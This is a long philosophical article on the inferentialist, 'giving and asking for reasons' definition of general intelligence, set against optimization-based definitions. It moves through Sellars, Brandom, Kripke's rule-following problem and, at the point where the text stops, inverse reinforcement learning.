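# The inferentialist account of general intelligence as giving and asking for reasons

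## Two ways of defining general intelligence

The inferentialist account of general intelligence is a philosophical theory of what a thinking being is, whether natural or artificial. It defines a general intelligence as something that can commit itself to claims, give reasons for them when others ask, and correct itself by standards that it can also revise. The account is named after inferentialism, the view that a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. The account comes from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale later applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine with abilities at least equal to those of humans. The main alternative definitions treat intelligence as the ability to reach goals.

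A system could win every game its operators give it, from chess and poker to a board game invented last week, without being able to explain why it moved a knight or retract a move as mistaken. Training might change its internal settings between games so that it plays the same position differently next time, but the system would never hold that its earlier move was wrong.

This system may be highly intelligent by an optimization-based definition, which equates intelligence with success in reaching goals across many environments. "General" here means broad, and a system is more intelligent the more kinds of situation it can handle and the better it does in them. It does not matter how the system gets its results, whether it understands anything, or who chose its goals. Computer scientists have proposed formal measures of intelligence in this sense. The game-player's score would depend on how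 much weight the measure gives to environments other than games.

Under the normative definition, the same system is not sapient at all. This definition equates general intelligence with the ability to give and ask for reasons under norms that the reasoners can revise. A system with this ability can make a claim, defend it against a challenge, challenge others, drop what it cannot defend, and criticise the standards that govern these exchanges. The ability is general because a reasoner can be asked for reasons on any subject, including its own standards. The game-player makes no claims, so it has nothing to defend or withdraw, and winning more games would not change that.

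The two definitions also give different results for someone who performs badly. A beginner who loses every week at a chess club ranks near the bottom on a scale of success at games. But she can say that she moved her bishop to protect a pawn, listen while her opponent points out that the pawn was never in danger, and agree that the move was a mistake. The normative definition counts this ability to give and respond to reasons as intelligence, and the winning machine lacks it.

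Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, adopts Alan Turing's test of intelligence, which a machine passes if people who talk to it cannot tell it from a human speaker. Intelligence in this sense, he says, is just the use of a language that one could use even if one had no other. He sees no point in refusing to count a machine as a thinker if it really is indistinguishable from other speakers, however long and wide-ranging the conversation. The definition therefore does not specify what a thinker must be made of.

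### Norms, reasons and concepts

A norm is a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect, whether or not anyone meets it. If the speed limit on a road is 30 miles an hour and every driver does 40, every driver is breaking the limit. Someone who inferred the limit only from the drivers' speeds would get it wrong.

Similarly, what causes a belief can differ from what justifies it. Suppose a juror thinks the defendant is guilty. The defendant looks like a man who once cheated the juror, and the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe. The resemblance could be the whole cause of the belief without supporting it, while the fingerprints support the belief even if the juror didn't hear the forensic evidence.

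The space of reasons is Sellars's name for the standing that a claim or a state has when someone can justify it and can use it to justify others. McDowell's *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* credits him with introducing the image. Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* holds that calling a state knowledge places it in the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. For example, a man who says that his neighbour knows the shop closes at six treats her as someone whose word on the matter others can rely on, and who could say, if asked, that she had read the sign on the door. His remark does not describe her brain.

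An inference is a step from one claim to another that the first supports. In a conversation about Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani and Mackay give the example of someone who says that a thing is blue, and so has also said that it is coloured and ruled out its being red. Logicians can add premises that make the step from "blue" to "coloured" formally valid, but the step is already good because of the concepts in it. Philosophers call this a material inference.

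On this account, a concept is a role in inference. According to Brandom's *Articulating Reasons*, grasping a concept means knowing in practice what else one is committed to by applying it, what would entitle one to apply it, and what would remove that entitlement. A small child who calls every woman who visits the house "aunt" has the word, but she has the concept, or is getting it, only when she can tell that an aunt must have a niece or nephew and that her father's sister is her aunt even if that sister never visits.

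These concepts let us separate two capacities that ordinary talk of "consciousness" tends to blur. Sentience is the capacity to feel, as a dog does when it burns its paw on a stove. Sapience is the capacity to use concepts and to answer for what one claims and does. The dog's owner exercises it when she insists that the stove was off and then has to admit that she left it on. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, treats sentience as something people share with many animals that have no language. He also hopes that inferentialism will clarify the prospects for sapience in computers, which he takes to be non-sentient because they are not alive. He makes this claim about sentience in a parenthesis, without argument, and the normative definition does not depend on it.

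Giving reasons takes at least two parties, or one person who takes both roles. A discursive practice is a social practice in which some acts count as claims, and participants can ask for and give reasons for those claims. For example, a woman says that there is no milk, and a man objects that he bought some yesterday. She looks behind the juice and takes back what she said. In Brandom's terms, she undertook a commitment and he questioned her entitlement to it. Being rational is then largely a skill, which Brandom describes in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* as telling in practice what is a reason for what, and good reasons from bad. In *Instantiating Sapience* (2019), a paper on building conceptual skills into machines, Ragno makes participation in this "game of giving and asking for reasons" a key criterion for separating sapient beings from everything else.

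### From Kant to Wolfendale

The account goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). As Brandom (2014) reads Kant in *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism*, whoever makes a judgement takes responsibility for drawing its consequences, finding reasons for it and giving up whatever conflicts with it. G. W. F. Hegel made this responsibility social by tracing norms to communities whose members recognize one another. Sellars's 1956 essay applied the normative idea to knowledge, including what people know just by looking. Tyler Burge called the essay "the most influential paper of the period", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) added a full theory of how claims get their meaning from the commitments and entitlements of speakers, and his *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) examined whether a program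 could build the ability to talk from simpler abilities. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, equated artificial general intelligence with the automation of discursive practices, and his *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) used a model community of automata to work out what such an intelligence would need. Wolfendale, whom Negarestani thanks in the 2014 essay, has also explored what a machine would need to count as a reasoner.

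The part of the normative definition about revisable norms draws most on Negarestani. He argues that rationality lies in acknowledging a law, whereas a falling stone merely conforms to one. A being that acknowledges a norm can work out what follows from it, find that the results conflict with its other commitments, and change the norm. He adds that the agent who does this need not be an individual person or a living thing. He also says explicitly that by "automation" he does not mean the identical repetition of a process "aimed at effective optimization". The account has therefore included the contrast with the optimization-based definition since it was first applied to AGI.

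### Three questions under one word

People often argue about the two definitions as if a new fact about machines could decide between them. Usually they have failed to separate the questions of what the word "intelligence" should mean, what a machine can do, and what makes a machine dangerous.

Brandom separates the meaning of the word "intelligence" from the abilities of machines by dividing the work between philosophy and cognitive science. Psychologists and AI researchers study how the "trick" of cognition is or might be done, while philosophers ask what counts as doing it. He thinks the researchers need an answer to the philosophers' question, since nobody can explain how a trick works without knowing which trick it is. Another thousand victories by the game-playing system would be evidence about its abilities but would not change what the word means.

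Arguments about how to define "general intelligence" have to appeal to something beyond the definitions themselves, such as the purpose for which people want the term. Negarestani and Mackay make a historical argument of this kind. Negarestani holds that Turing, in "Intelligent Machinery", already wanted a mind that could develop as a child does, and that researchers settled for algorithms that solve particular tasks when their models of the mind fell short. He says AGI research began as a return to the older ambition. If he is right, a definition that covers only solving tasks leaves out what the founders of the field wanted. But this is a claim about their intentions, and other researchers may have different purposes. The normative definition does not help a researcher who wants to compare a rat, a chess program and a trading algorithm on a single scale.

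The single scale also has a respectable philosophical tradition behind it. On Brandom's account, the classical American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey saw intelligence as continuous, from a hunting animal's skill to a physicist's theories. They could find a rigid, unlearned form of it even in the fly-wheel governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. They would place the game-player and the beginner at the chess club on the same scale. Brandom starts instead from the differences between concept users and everything else, and he presents this as a choice of strategy. He writes that theorists who start from what all clever creatures share risk understating the differences, and that his own approach carries the opposite risk. He treats the sharpness of the boundary and the possibility of intermediate cases as separate questions. The rest of the theory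 therefore has to justify the normative definition's verdict that the game-player is "not sapient at all".

The choice of definition doesn't change what a machine can do, which is a matter for observation and engineering. The game-playing machine has the same win rate under either definition, and the same ability or inability to answer a question about its moves. Whether any machine could meet the normative definition is also partly an empirical question, because Brandom thinks only empirical work can show whether the ability to talk breaks down into abilities that something could have without being able to talk. Loose definitions of AGI obscure how many abilities are involved. Ragno describes it as AI that can perform human tasks "or" experience consciousness and awareness. A machine might do the first without the second, and neither is the same as being able to justify a claim.

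How dangerous a machine is depends on what it can bring about, which goals it pursues and whether anyone can stop it. A machine that is not sapient can still be harmful. If the "game" that the operators gave the winning system were a currency market, the system could ruin many people without reasoning at all. Sapience does not make an agent harmless either, since swindlers also give and ask for reasons. A high score for reaching goals does not show which goals a machine will have.

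In the conversation with Mackay, Negarestani asks why an AGI would want to make coffee that tastes good to human beings. This remark is easy to misread because it could be about the meaning of the word "AGI" or a forecast. As a remark about the word, it is consistent with his definition, because a machine that could only ever serve a fixed human taste would be unable to revise its own standards and so would not be an AGI in his sense. As a forecast, it would need another premise, because engineers could still build a very capable machine that pursued one fixed goal and never questioned it.

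## Sellars on the difference between a knower and a reliable responder

The normative definition sharply distinguishes a machine that wins every chess game from a beginner who can explain her moves. In 1956 Sellars argued for such a distinction using a much simpler ability, telling the colour of something by looking at it. On his view, a driver can know that a car is red and a traffic camera cannot, even though the camera may sort red cars from green ones with fewer mistakes than a tired driver.

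The camera is a reliable responder, a thing that regularly reacts to a feature of its surroundings whether or not it understands it. If seeing that a car is red only meant reacting reliably to red cars, the camera and the driver would differ only in degree, and the pragmatists' single scale of intelligence would apply to both. Sellars argues against this view, starting from a mistake he finds in most major philosophical systems.

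### The myth of the given

A detective sees mud on the carpet and infers that someone came in from the garden. Many philosophers have concluded that knowledge must rest on states like seeing the mud, which involve no inference, since a chain of beliefs that each needed support from another would never end. The myth of the given is the idea that some states can justify beliefs without needing any other knowledge or learned concepts. Sellars agrees that the detective sees the mud without inferring it, but he denies that her seeing it would be knowledge if she knew nothing else.

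Philosophers have treated many things as given, including physical objects, universals and first principles. Sellars begins with sense data, which were popular in the early twentieth century. On a sense-datum theory, a person who looks at a tomato is directly aware of a red patch in her experience, which he calls a sense content, and her knowledge of the tomato rests on that awareness. He argues that the classical versions of the theory commit their defenders to three claims that cannot all be true:

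- A. Anyone who senses a red sense content thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- B. The ability to sense sense contents is unlearned.
- C. The ability to know that something is so, for example that a thing is red, is learned.

If sensing a red patch involves knowing that it is red (A), and babies can sense one without learning to (B), then babies know facts without having learned to, which contradicts C. Any two of the claims rule out the third.

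A theorist who gives up A can keep sensations, but they no longer count as knowledge. They might still be necessary for it, as a working retina is. Giving up B makes sensing a learned skill, which separates it from the itches, tickles and afterimages that were supposed to be familiar examples of it. Giving up C means people can classify things under general kinds without having learned to, which empiricists have usually denied.

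Sellars thinks sense-datum theory confuses two reasonable ideas, that people and animals have sensations without training and that people know some things without inferring them. He rejects the claim that having a sensation is already knowing something. A baby can have a sensation of a red triangle, but the sensation isn't knowledge about anything.

The triad works best against empiricists. A philosopher who believes in innate concepts can easily reject C, and the triad gives her no reason not to. Hicks (2020) notes in *Sellars, Price, and the Myth of the Given* that some doubt whether the attack is valid at all. He traces the doubt partly to readers who assume that Sellars's concern is foundationalism, the view that knowledge rests on beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. The triad also covers only one version of the given, so Sellars needs a further argument against the others.

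### The necktie shop

Sellars tells a story about a necktie seller, John, to answer someone who gives up sense data but still claims to know that a tomato looks red to them without knowing anything else. John has only ever looked at things in normal light. Every evening he goes through his stock saying "This is red" and "That is green", and his neighbours agree. Then someone installs electric lighting in the shop. John offers a customer, Jim, a tie that he calls green, and Jim takes him outside, where they see that it is blue. John suggests that electricity changes the colour of ties. Jim replies that this would be a strange kind of change, and that John never saw that the tie was green, because nobody can see that a tie is green when it isn't.

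At first, John still wants to say "green" under the lamp, but he remembers what happened and says "blue", which is now an inference rather than a report of what he sees. Later he learns to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see." Sellars argues that John has learned to make the old claim without endorsing it, rather than to notice a new and safer kind of fact about how the tie appears. "John sees that the tie is green" and "The tie looks green to John" both credit his experience with the claim that the tie is green, but a speaker endorses that claim only in the first case and leaves its truth open in the second.

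This explains why people are so rarely wrong about how things look to them, since they have made no claim about the tie that could turn out false. It also explains how a tie can look red without looking scarlet or any other particular shade. Claims can be unspecific, as when someone believes that a monument is tall without believing it is any particular height. The missing shade would be odd if "looking red" described a patch in the mind, because a patch ought to have some definite shade.

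If Sellars is right, nobody could learn "looks green" first and then use it to learn "is green". John has to be able to claim that a tie is green before he can withhold that claim by saying that it looks green. A thing is red if and only if it would look red to standard observers in standard conditions, but Sellars says this can't define "red", since "standard conditions" just means conditions in which things look the colour they are.

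Sellars also argues that a person can have the concept of green only as part of a "whole battery of concepts". She must be able to tell colours by looking, and must know which conditions are right for doing so. To know that, she needs concepts of daylight, lamps, objects that keep their colour when carried outdoors, and other colours that a thing might have instead.

Sellars accepts that children learn colours by picking up habits of response one at a time, over years, but he denies that any single habit is a concept before the rest are in place. His own story makes this hard to accept in full. Before the lamp arrived, John had no idea that lighting could mislead him, yet most people would say that he knew which of his ties were green. The story better fits a weaker claim, that John needed some related concepts, such as red, and had to know that a green tie isn't red.

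### The thermometer, the parrot and the child

One could still try to say that an observation report is a reliable verbal response. On this proposal, which Sellars connects with what the philosopher H. H. Price called the "thermometer view", a person's "This is green" expresses knowledge if she tends to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars thinks the proposal leaves something out, and he sets two conditions for a report to express observational knowledge:

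1. The report is a reliable sign of the fact, so that others can infer the fact from it.
2. The person who makes the report knows that reports of this kind are reliable signs.

A good thermometer meets the first condition, because a nurse can infer from its reading that the patient has a fever. But the thermometer doesn't know that its readings are reliable, that a temperature of 40 degrees is dangerous, or that a patient at 40 degrees can't also be at 37.

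A reliable responder doesn't become a knower by responding in words. Suppose an owner teaches a parrot to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom discusses pigeons and parrots in an essay that Amoretti, Penco and Pitto (2009) published in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Bob Brandom's Recent Philosophy of Language*. He separates two abilities that an observer needs, responding reliably to green things and using the concept green in that response. The birds have only the first, so the parrot's squawk doesn't commit it to anything. A colour-blind adult can't respond reliably to green things, but she has the concept because she knows that a green light means traffic may go and that a green tomato isn't ripe. If a friend tells her that a tomato is green, she can draw the right conclusions.

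Brandom concludes from this that no language could consist only of observation reports, because a report is a claim only if it can serve as a premise for further claims that are not observations.

A two-year-old who says "red" when she sees strawberries and fire engines is a harder case than the parrot. She may respond just as reliably, but she may also accept that a red strawberry is green as well, which she will object to in a few years. By Sellars's conditions, her early reports do not express knowledge, even though they sound the same as later reports that do.

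The parrot and the child fail Sellars's test for knowledge for different reasons, and the rest of the argument depends on this difference. The parrot has no concept of red. The child may soon have the concept, and know that red things aren't green, but still have no view about whether her colour reports are reliable. Someone can therefore accept Sellars's account of concepts but reject his demand that knowers know their own reliability.

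### How a first report could be knowledge

That demand seems to start a regress. To know by looking that a tie is green, Jones must already know that his reports of green are reliable. He could apparently learn this only from earlier cases in which he said "green" and the thing was green. But to have observed those cases, he would already have had to know that his reports were reliable. The same would be true of any observation before those, so he could never have made a first one.

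Sellars replies that Jones needs this knowledge now but need not have had it earlier. Jones can now cite past occasions when he correctly called something green. For these to count as evidence, he must remember them now, but he need not have known at the time what he was seeing. As a toddler, he said the right word in front of the right things because people had trained him to. Those early episodes weren't knowledge when they happened, but they can become evidence once he has the concepts to describe them.

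The reply removes the regress in time, but it relies heavily on memory. Few adults can recall a single occasion on which they named a colour at the age of two, and people normally remember facts because they once knew them. Jones is more likely to rely on the fact that others have rarely corrected him. That is good evidence, but it also rests on observation, because he had to see and hear them agree.

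This leaves a circle, because observation reports support the general belief that observers are reliable, and that belief gives the reports their authority. Sellars accepts that support runs in both directions. He rejects both the picture of knowledge as a building on foundations and the picture of it as a snake with its tail in its mouth, because both are static. He says inquiry is rational because it corrects itself and can question any claim, "though not all at once". For example, John gave up his report about the blue tie because of what he believed about ties, and in another case he might have given up the belief because of a report. A critic can still reply that people could correct their beliefs for centuries and remain wrong about the world. *Sellars, givenness, and epistemic priority* (2006) argues that Sellars never developed his case well enough on this point, or on what a knower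 must be aware of.

### Whether reliability is enough

Externalists hold that a person can know something because of how her belief is connected to the world, even if she knows nothing about that connection. The best-known version is reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that a belief has the right status if it comes from reliable cognitive processes or faculties. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong defended an early version in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), and used the thermometer as his model for knowledge that doesn't rest on inference. Alvin Goldman developed another. Both roughly accept Sellars's first condition and reject his second.

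Their case is strong where the second condition is most demanding. A man who has never thought about whether his eyesight is reliable still seems to know that there is a chair in front of him. Philosophers who side with Sellars have answered with examples such as Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees but has no idea why he thinks so. Many readers feel that he doesn't know it. *Knowledge and Reliability* replies that the best-known examples are ambiguous, and that the intuition may be at fault, not Goldman's theory. The examples are therefore weak support for Sellars.

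Reliabilists do not have to say that thermometers know anything, because their theory is about which true beliefs are knowledge, and a thermometer has no beliefs. If having a belief requires concepts, and having concepts requires some grasp of what follows from what, reliabilists can agree with everything Brandom says about the parrot. They would then disagree with Sellars only about what turns a belief into knowledge. The definition of sapience depends mainly on his claim about concepts, so it could survive even if reliabilists are right to reject his second condition.

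William Alston objects to Sellars on different grounds. He argues that a belief can be immediately justified, meaning justified by something other than the believer's other justified beliefs. In his view, attempts to show that such beliefs depend on others after all confuse two levels, being justified and showing that one is justified. A woman with a headache may be justified in believing that she has one without having any belief about how reliable people are about headaches, though she would need such a belief to show that she was justified. Sellars connects the two levels mainly because he holds that a report expresses knowledge only if the speaker in some sense recognises its authority, which is close to what Alston denies.

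Alston (2002), in *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"*, goes further and defends a nonconceptual awareness of particular things, which he considers central to perception. On this view, a tomato is present to the person who looks at it before she classifies it as anything. Sellars would object that knowledge is of facts, such as that the tomato is red, and that the tomato's presence doesn't favour that claim over the claim that it is round. Alston can reply that how the tomato appears determines which claim is favoured. They disagree over whether something that is not itself a claim can be a reason for one.

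Sellars's followers also disagree about the role of experience in knowledge. Brandom reads him as allowing experience only a causal role in how people acquire knowledge, much as the lamp has a causal role in John's wanting to say "green". McDowell (2019) attacks that reading in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, arguing that Sellars's target is traditional empiricism, on which experience yields knowledge that presupposes no other knowledge of the world. On McDowell's reading, looking at the tie in daylight can give John knowledge, as long as he already knows some other things.

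Critics also complain that, on Sellars's account, infants and animals know nothing. A dog that runs to the cupboard where its owner keeps the biscuits seems to know where they are. Sellars can accept that the dog smells biscuits, feels hungry and has learned where to go. But he has to deny that it knows the biscuits are in the cupboard in the sense that its owner does, since she could be asked how she knows. Part of this dispute is about the word "know", and Sellars could apply the word to the dog and still keep his distinction. A later section discusses whether animals can reason without language. Children are a bigger problem for Sellars, because there is no obvious moment when a child's "red" stops being a response and becomes a claim.

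### Brandom's barns

Brandom gives reliability a larger role than Sellars did. On Zalabardo's (2017) reading of Brandom in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, someone who calls a belief knowledge attributes a commitment to the believer, attributes entitlement to that commitment, and undertakes the same commitment. A parent can attribute entitlement to her daughter because the girl is reliable about colours, even if the girl has never considered her own reliability. The knowledge about reliability can then belong to the person who judges the report. This softens Sellars's second condition and accounts better for the child, but the parrot still doesn't qualify as a knower because it has no commitments to be entitled to.

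Brandom then argues that reliability cannot replace reasons, because facts about the world don't settle whether someone is reliable. He adapts a case that Goldman used in 1976. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the original, Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly tells his son, "That's a barn." But he happens to be surrounded by barn façades, which look like barns from the road. Goldman concluded that Henry doesn't know it's a barn, because his way of spotting barns is unreliable in that area.

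In Brandom's version, the county has one real barn and 999 façades, so Henry is unreliable there. The state's other 99 counties have only real barns, so he is reliable in the state as a whole. Most other states in the country are full of façades, so he is unreliable in the country. In the world as a whole most barns are real, so he is reliable there. His eyes, his belief and the barn are the same in every case. Brandom concludes that nothing in the world makes one of these areas the right one for judging Henry's reliability, and that the choice depends on the interests of whoever is assessing him.

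Zalabardo thinks probability can settle the matter without anyone's interests. He asks how much likelier Henry is to believe that there is a barn when there is one than when there isn't, and he requires this ratio to be high:

pr(Henry believes "barn" | barn) ÷ pr(Henry believes "barn" | no barn)

Suppose that Henry always recognises real barns, always mistakes façades for barns and never mistakes empty fields for them. The ratio's denominator is then the probability that he is facing a façade, given that he isn't facing a barn. If that probability is one half, the ratio is only 2, and if it is one in a hundred, the ratio is 100. Every façade counts, but Zalabardo gives less weight to those that Henry is less likely to be facing, and he assumes for simplicity that this likelihood falls with distance. The 999 façades nearby therefore defeat Henry's claim to knowledge, while façades in distant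 states hardly matter.

This answers the case as Brandom tells it, but it is less clear that it removes the need to choose. If Henry is on a coach tour that stops only at real barns, he is unlikely to face a façade even in that county, and someone has to decide whether to treat him as a visitor to the county or as a passenger on the coach. Zalabardo says that the laws of nature determine the probabilities, but it is hard to see how laws alone could make Henry more likely to be near where he happens to be.

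Brandom also accepts that people can occasionally know things for which they can give no reason. He can make sense of a community whose members form beliefs only when they think they have reasons, but he finds it at least unclear whether a community could have beliefs without ever being able to give reasons for them. Zalabardo replies that even if it couldn't, knowledge without adequate reasons need not be rare. A woman might reliably recognise her brother on the stairs and say she knows him by his squeaking shoes, when she is really responding to his limp. Her reason is bad, but she still seems to know that it is him.

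The reply damages Brandom's theory of knowledge more than his account of sapience. The woman on the stairs can be wrong about how she knows it is her brother, and he can point out that he has changed his shoes. She would then have to find a better reason or admit that she can't explain how she knows. A microphone that identified him just as reliably would have no explanation to correct.

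## Following a rule, matching a pattern and having a goal

The woman on the stairs has to give up her explanation when her brother points out his new shoes, because it fails by standards she accepts. The normative definition assumes that people have such standards, but it is hard to say what it means to have one. Brandom opens *Making It Explicit* with two answers he thinks fail. Regulism holds that people follow a rule by consulting a statement of it, perhaps silently, while regularism holds that they follow it by behaving in a regular way. Maroldi (2015) notes that Brandom finds both ideas analysed and rejected in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, and that Sellars had also examined them in "Some Reflections on Language Games".

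### Rules for applying rules

A library has a rule that readers pay ten pence for each day a book is late. A new clerk wonders whether Sundays count. The librarian adds a second rule, that days when the library is closed are free, and the clerk wonders whether this includes a day when it closed at noon. The clerk could misapply any rule the librarian adds. If he always needed another rule to apply a rule correctly, he could never apply the first one correctly.

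The same is true of words. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, imagines someone who takes the rule for "green" to mean that it is correct to call green things "green" until tomorrow and blue things "green" from then on. A second rule could forbid this reading, but she could misread that rule too.

Brandom concludes that people can follow stated rules only because they can already do some things correctly without consulting a rule. He calls the norms involved "implicit in practice", and he needs to explain what makes a practice contain one norm and not another.

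### Plus and quus

The regularist explains the norm as whatever pattern people's behaviour shows. Brandom objects that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns, which continue in different ways. This objection is called the gerrymandering problem, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to include whichever voters one likes.

Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has done thousands of sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function that he calls "quus":

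x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. Now someone asks her for 68 + 57. She should say 125 if she has been using "+" to mean plus, and 5 if she has been using it to mean quus. Kripke imagines a sceptic who accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

She might answer that she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except when one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She has explained one rule by another, so the clerk's problem now applies to the rule for counting.

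Or she might say that she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her. This appeals to her dispositions, which are what she would do in situations that may never arise. Kripke replies that her dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions also include her mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry when she is tired, they fit a function that counts the resulting answers as right. Brandom relies on this second point. "If whatever one is disposed to do counts for that reason as right", he argues, there is no difference between right and wrong.

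The sceptic's argument applies to people as much as to machines. It cannot show that an accountant follows rules while her spreadsheet only matches patterns, because her past sums are as consistent with quus as the spreadsheet's are.

### Sellars's bees and clocks

Sellars looked for something between obeying a rule and happening to conform to one. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the dance leads other bees to the flowers. The bee doesn't know any rules for dancing, but its turns don't fit the pattern by accident. Bees evolved to make them because such dances helped colonies survive. Sellars calls this pattern-governed behaviour, meaning behaviour that happens because it belongs to a pattern, although the creature need not have the pattern in mind.

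Sellars thinks that pattern-governed behaviour comes mostly from training in people, as it comes from natural selection in bees. In later essays he explains this with two kinds of rule. Some rules are about what someone ought to do, and only someone who understands such a rule can obey it. Others are about how things ought to be, such as that a clock ought to strike on the quarter-hour. The clock can't obey this rule, but the rule implies that the clockmaker ought to make it strike then. In the same way, a toddler ought to say "red" when someone shows her a strawberry and asks its colour. Her father knows this and corrects her when she says "blue". Her early answers are pattern-governed. Once she has the concepts to state the rule, she can obey it herself and correct her younger brother.

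This removes the regress for the toddler, who doesn't have to understand a rule to learn to talk. But her father has to know how she ought to answer. If his knowledge consists in having a stated rule in mind, one can ask how he knows how to apply it. If it consists in responses his own parents trained into him, they made only finitely many corrections, which fit many patterns. Sellars explains how a norm could pass from one generation to the next, but he says less about what makes it that norm rather than another.

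### Why sanctions do not settle it

Brandom answers by looking at how people treat each other's behaviour. He imagines a community without language where people must show a leaf from a certain kind of tree to enter a certain hut. The others use sticks to beat anyone who tries to go in without one. This improves on simple regularism because it separates what people do from what they treat as correct.

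But the beatings are also behaviour. Suppose everyone who has entered safely so far was carrying an oak leaf, which has lobed edges. The beatings fit both a norm that requires an oak leaf and a norm that requires any lobed leaf. Then a man arrives with a maple leaf, which is also lobed. If the others beat him, this shows how they treat people with maple leaves, but not whether they were right to beat him. They may have made a mistake, as a drunken guard would if he beat a man with an oak leaf. The community could punish guards who beat the wrong people, but those punishments would also be finite in number and could also be mistaken.

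Brandom recognises the difficulty. He allows that some sanctions are changes of status, such as losing the right to attend a feast, and that these may be describable only in normative terms. Hattiangadi argues that this doesn't help him. In her example, John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma attributes commitments to him. In a community without concepts, this can only mean that Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. Later she punishes him, but nothing in her behaviour determines whether he broke a commitment to say "that's not blue" or one to say "that's not grue", where "grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

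One could add that Emma knows which commitment she is attributing to John. She would then be applying a rule about what follows from "that's red". She could apply it correctly or incorrectly, so one would need to explain how she grasps it. Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom has to choose between the gerrymandering problem and the regress, the two difficulties he set out to avoid.

### "Norms all the way down"

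Brandom replies that he never meant to build norms out of behaviour describable without normative words. In his view, it is "norms all the way down". People make performances correct or incorrect by assessing them, and their assessments can also be correct or incorrect. He denies that there is a lower level at which facts about beatings and dispositions determine the norms.

Hattiangadi considers several ways to understand this. The members of the community might detect norms that are already there. But Brandom says that people make norms, and an ability to detect them would be as mysterious as the abilities he wants to avoid. Or we who describe the community might supply the norms by interpreting its members' behaviour in our own terms, much as anthropologists do when they visit a people whose language they don't know. But Brandom's community is supposed to show how there could be norms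 before anyone could state one, and it can't show this if its norms depend on interpreters who can already talk. Finally, Brandom might take norms for granted. Hattiangadi thinks this is a respectable position for someone who argues for it, as McDowell does when he denies that a thought is something that needs interpreting. Brandom gives no such argument, and he says he intends to meet the conditions that Wittgenstein's problem imposes.

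Her objection is convincing against the claim that sanctions explain norms, but less damaging to the rest of Brandom's theory of claims and reasons, which she praises as detailed and subtle. Similarly, we can explain what castling is without explaining how chess came to have rules. Still, even a sympathetic reader has to accept that Brandom promises more in the opening chapter than he delivers. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls it one of the most unsatisfactory sections of the work.

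A blog post, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), suggests that Brandom could stop requiring norms to be fully determinate. It responds to the philosopher David Roden, who argues that Brandom's theory explains very little if a norm's content depends on the background practices of whoever attributes it. The post replies that each thing Brandom adds to past behaviour, first dispositions and then sanctions, rules out some candidate norms without ever leaving just one. What remains may be definite enough for us to say that people mean things. The post connects this with Brandom's later work on Hegel, which discusses judges in a system of precedent. A judge has to make sense of earlier decisions, but they don't dictate her verdict, and her ruling helps settle what the law is for later judges.

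This describes law well, and perhaps the hut, where the community may never have considered maple leaves. It describes arithmetic badly. If past practice left it partly open what "+" meant for large numbers, 125 became the right answer to 68 + 57 only when people started to accept it, but almost everyone thinks it was already right.

The normative definition can do without an explanation of norms in non-normative terms, which naturalistic accounts try to provide. But without one, the definition is harder to apply. If no record of behaviour determines which norm someone is following, a transcript of a machine's conversations can't prove that it is following norms of reasoning and not just producing sentences that fit them. People can't prove this about each other either, and they deal with that by holding each other to what they say.

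### Working out a goal from behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to work out what someone wants from what she does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in their 2000 paper "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward, which is a number for each situation the system can be in. The system then learns a policy, or way of acting, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward.

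Ng and Russell work out which rewards would make an observed policy the best one. A reward qualifies if, in every situation, following the policy brings at least as much expected reward as first taking any other action and then following the policy. A reward of zero everywhere qualifies for any policy, because every action then brings the same total. Many other rewards usually qualify too, and doubling any of these gives another.

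To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell prefer those under which departing from the policy would greatly reduce the total reward, and they add a penalty for large rewards to favour simple solutions. The zero reward does poorly on the first criterion because every policy then earns the same total. But both criteria are assumptions about what a plausible goal looks like, and they don't come from the observed behaviour.

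They also assume that the person acts as well as possible for her reward. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains whatever biases the agent has. An observer sees only π and has to work out both R and p.

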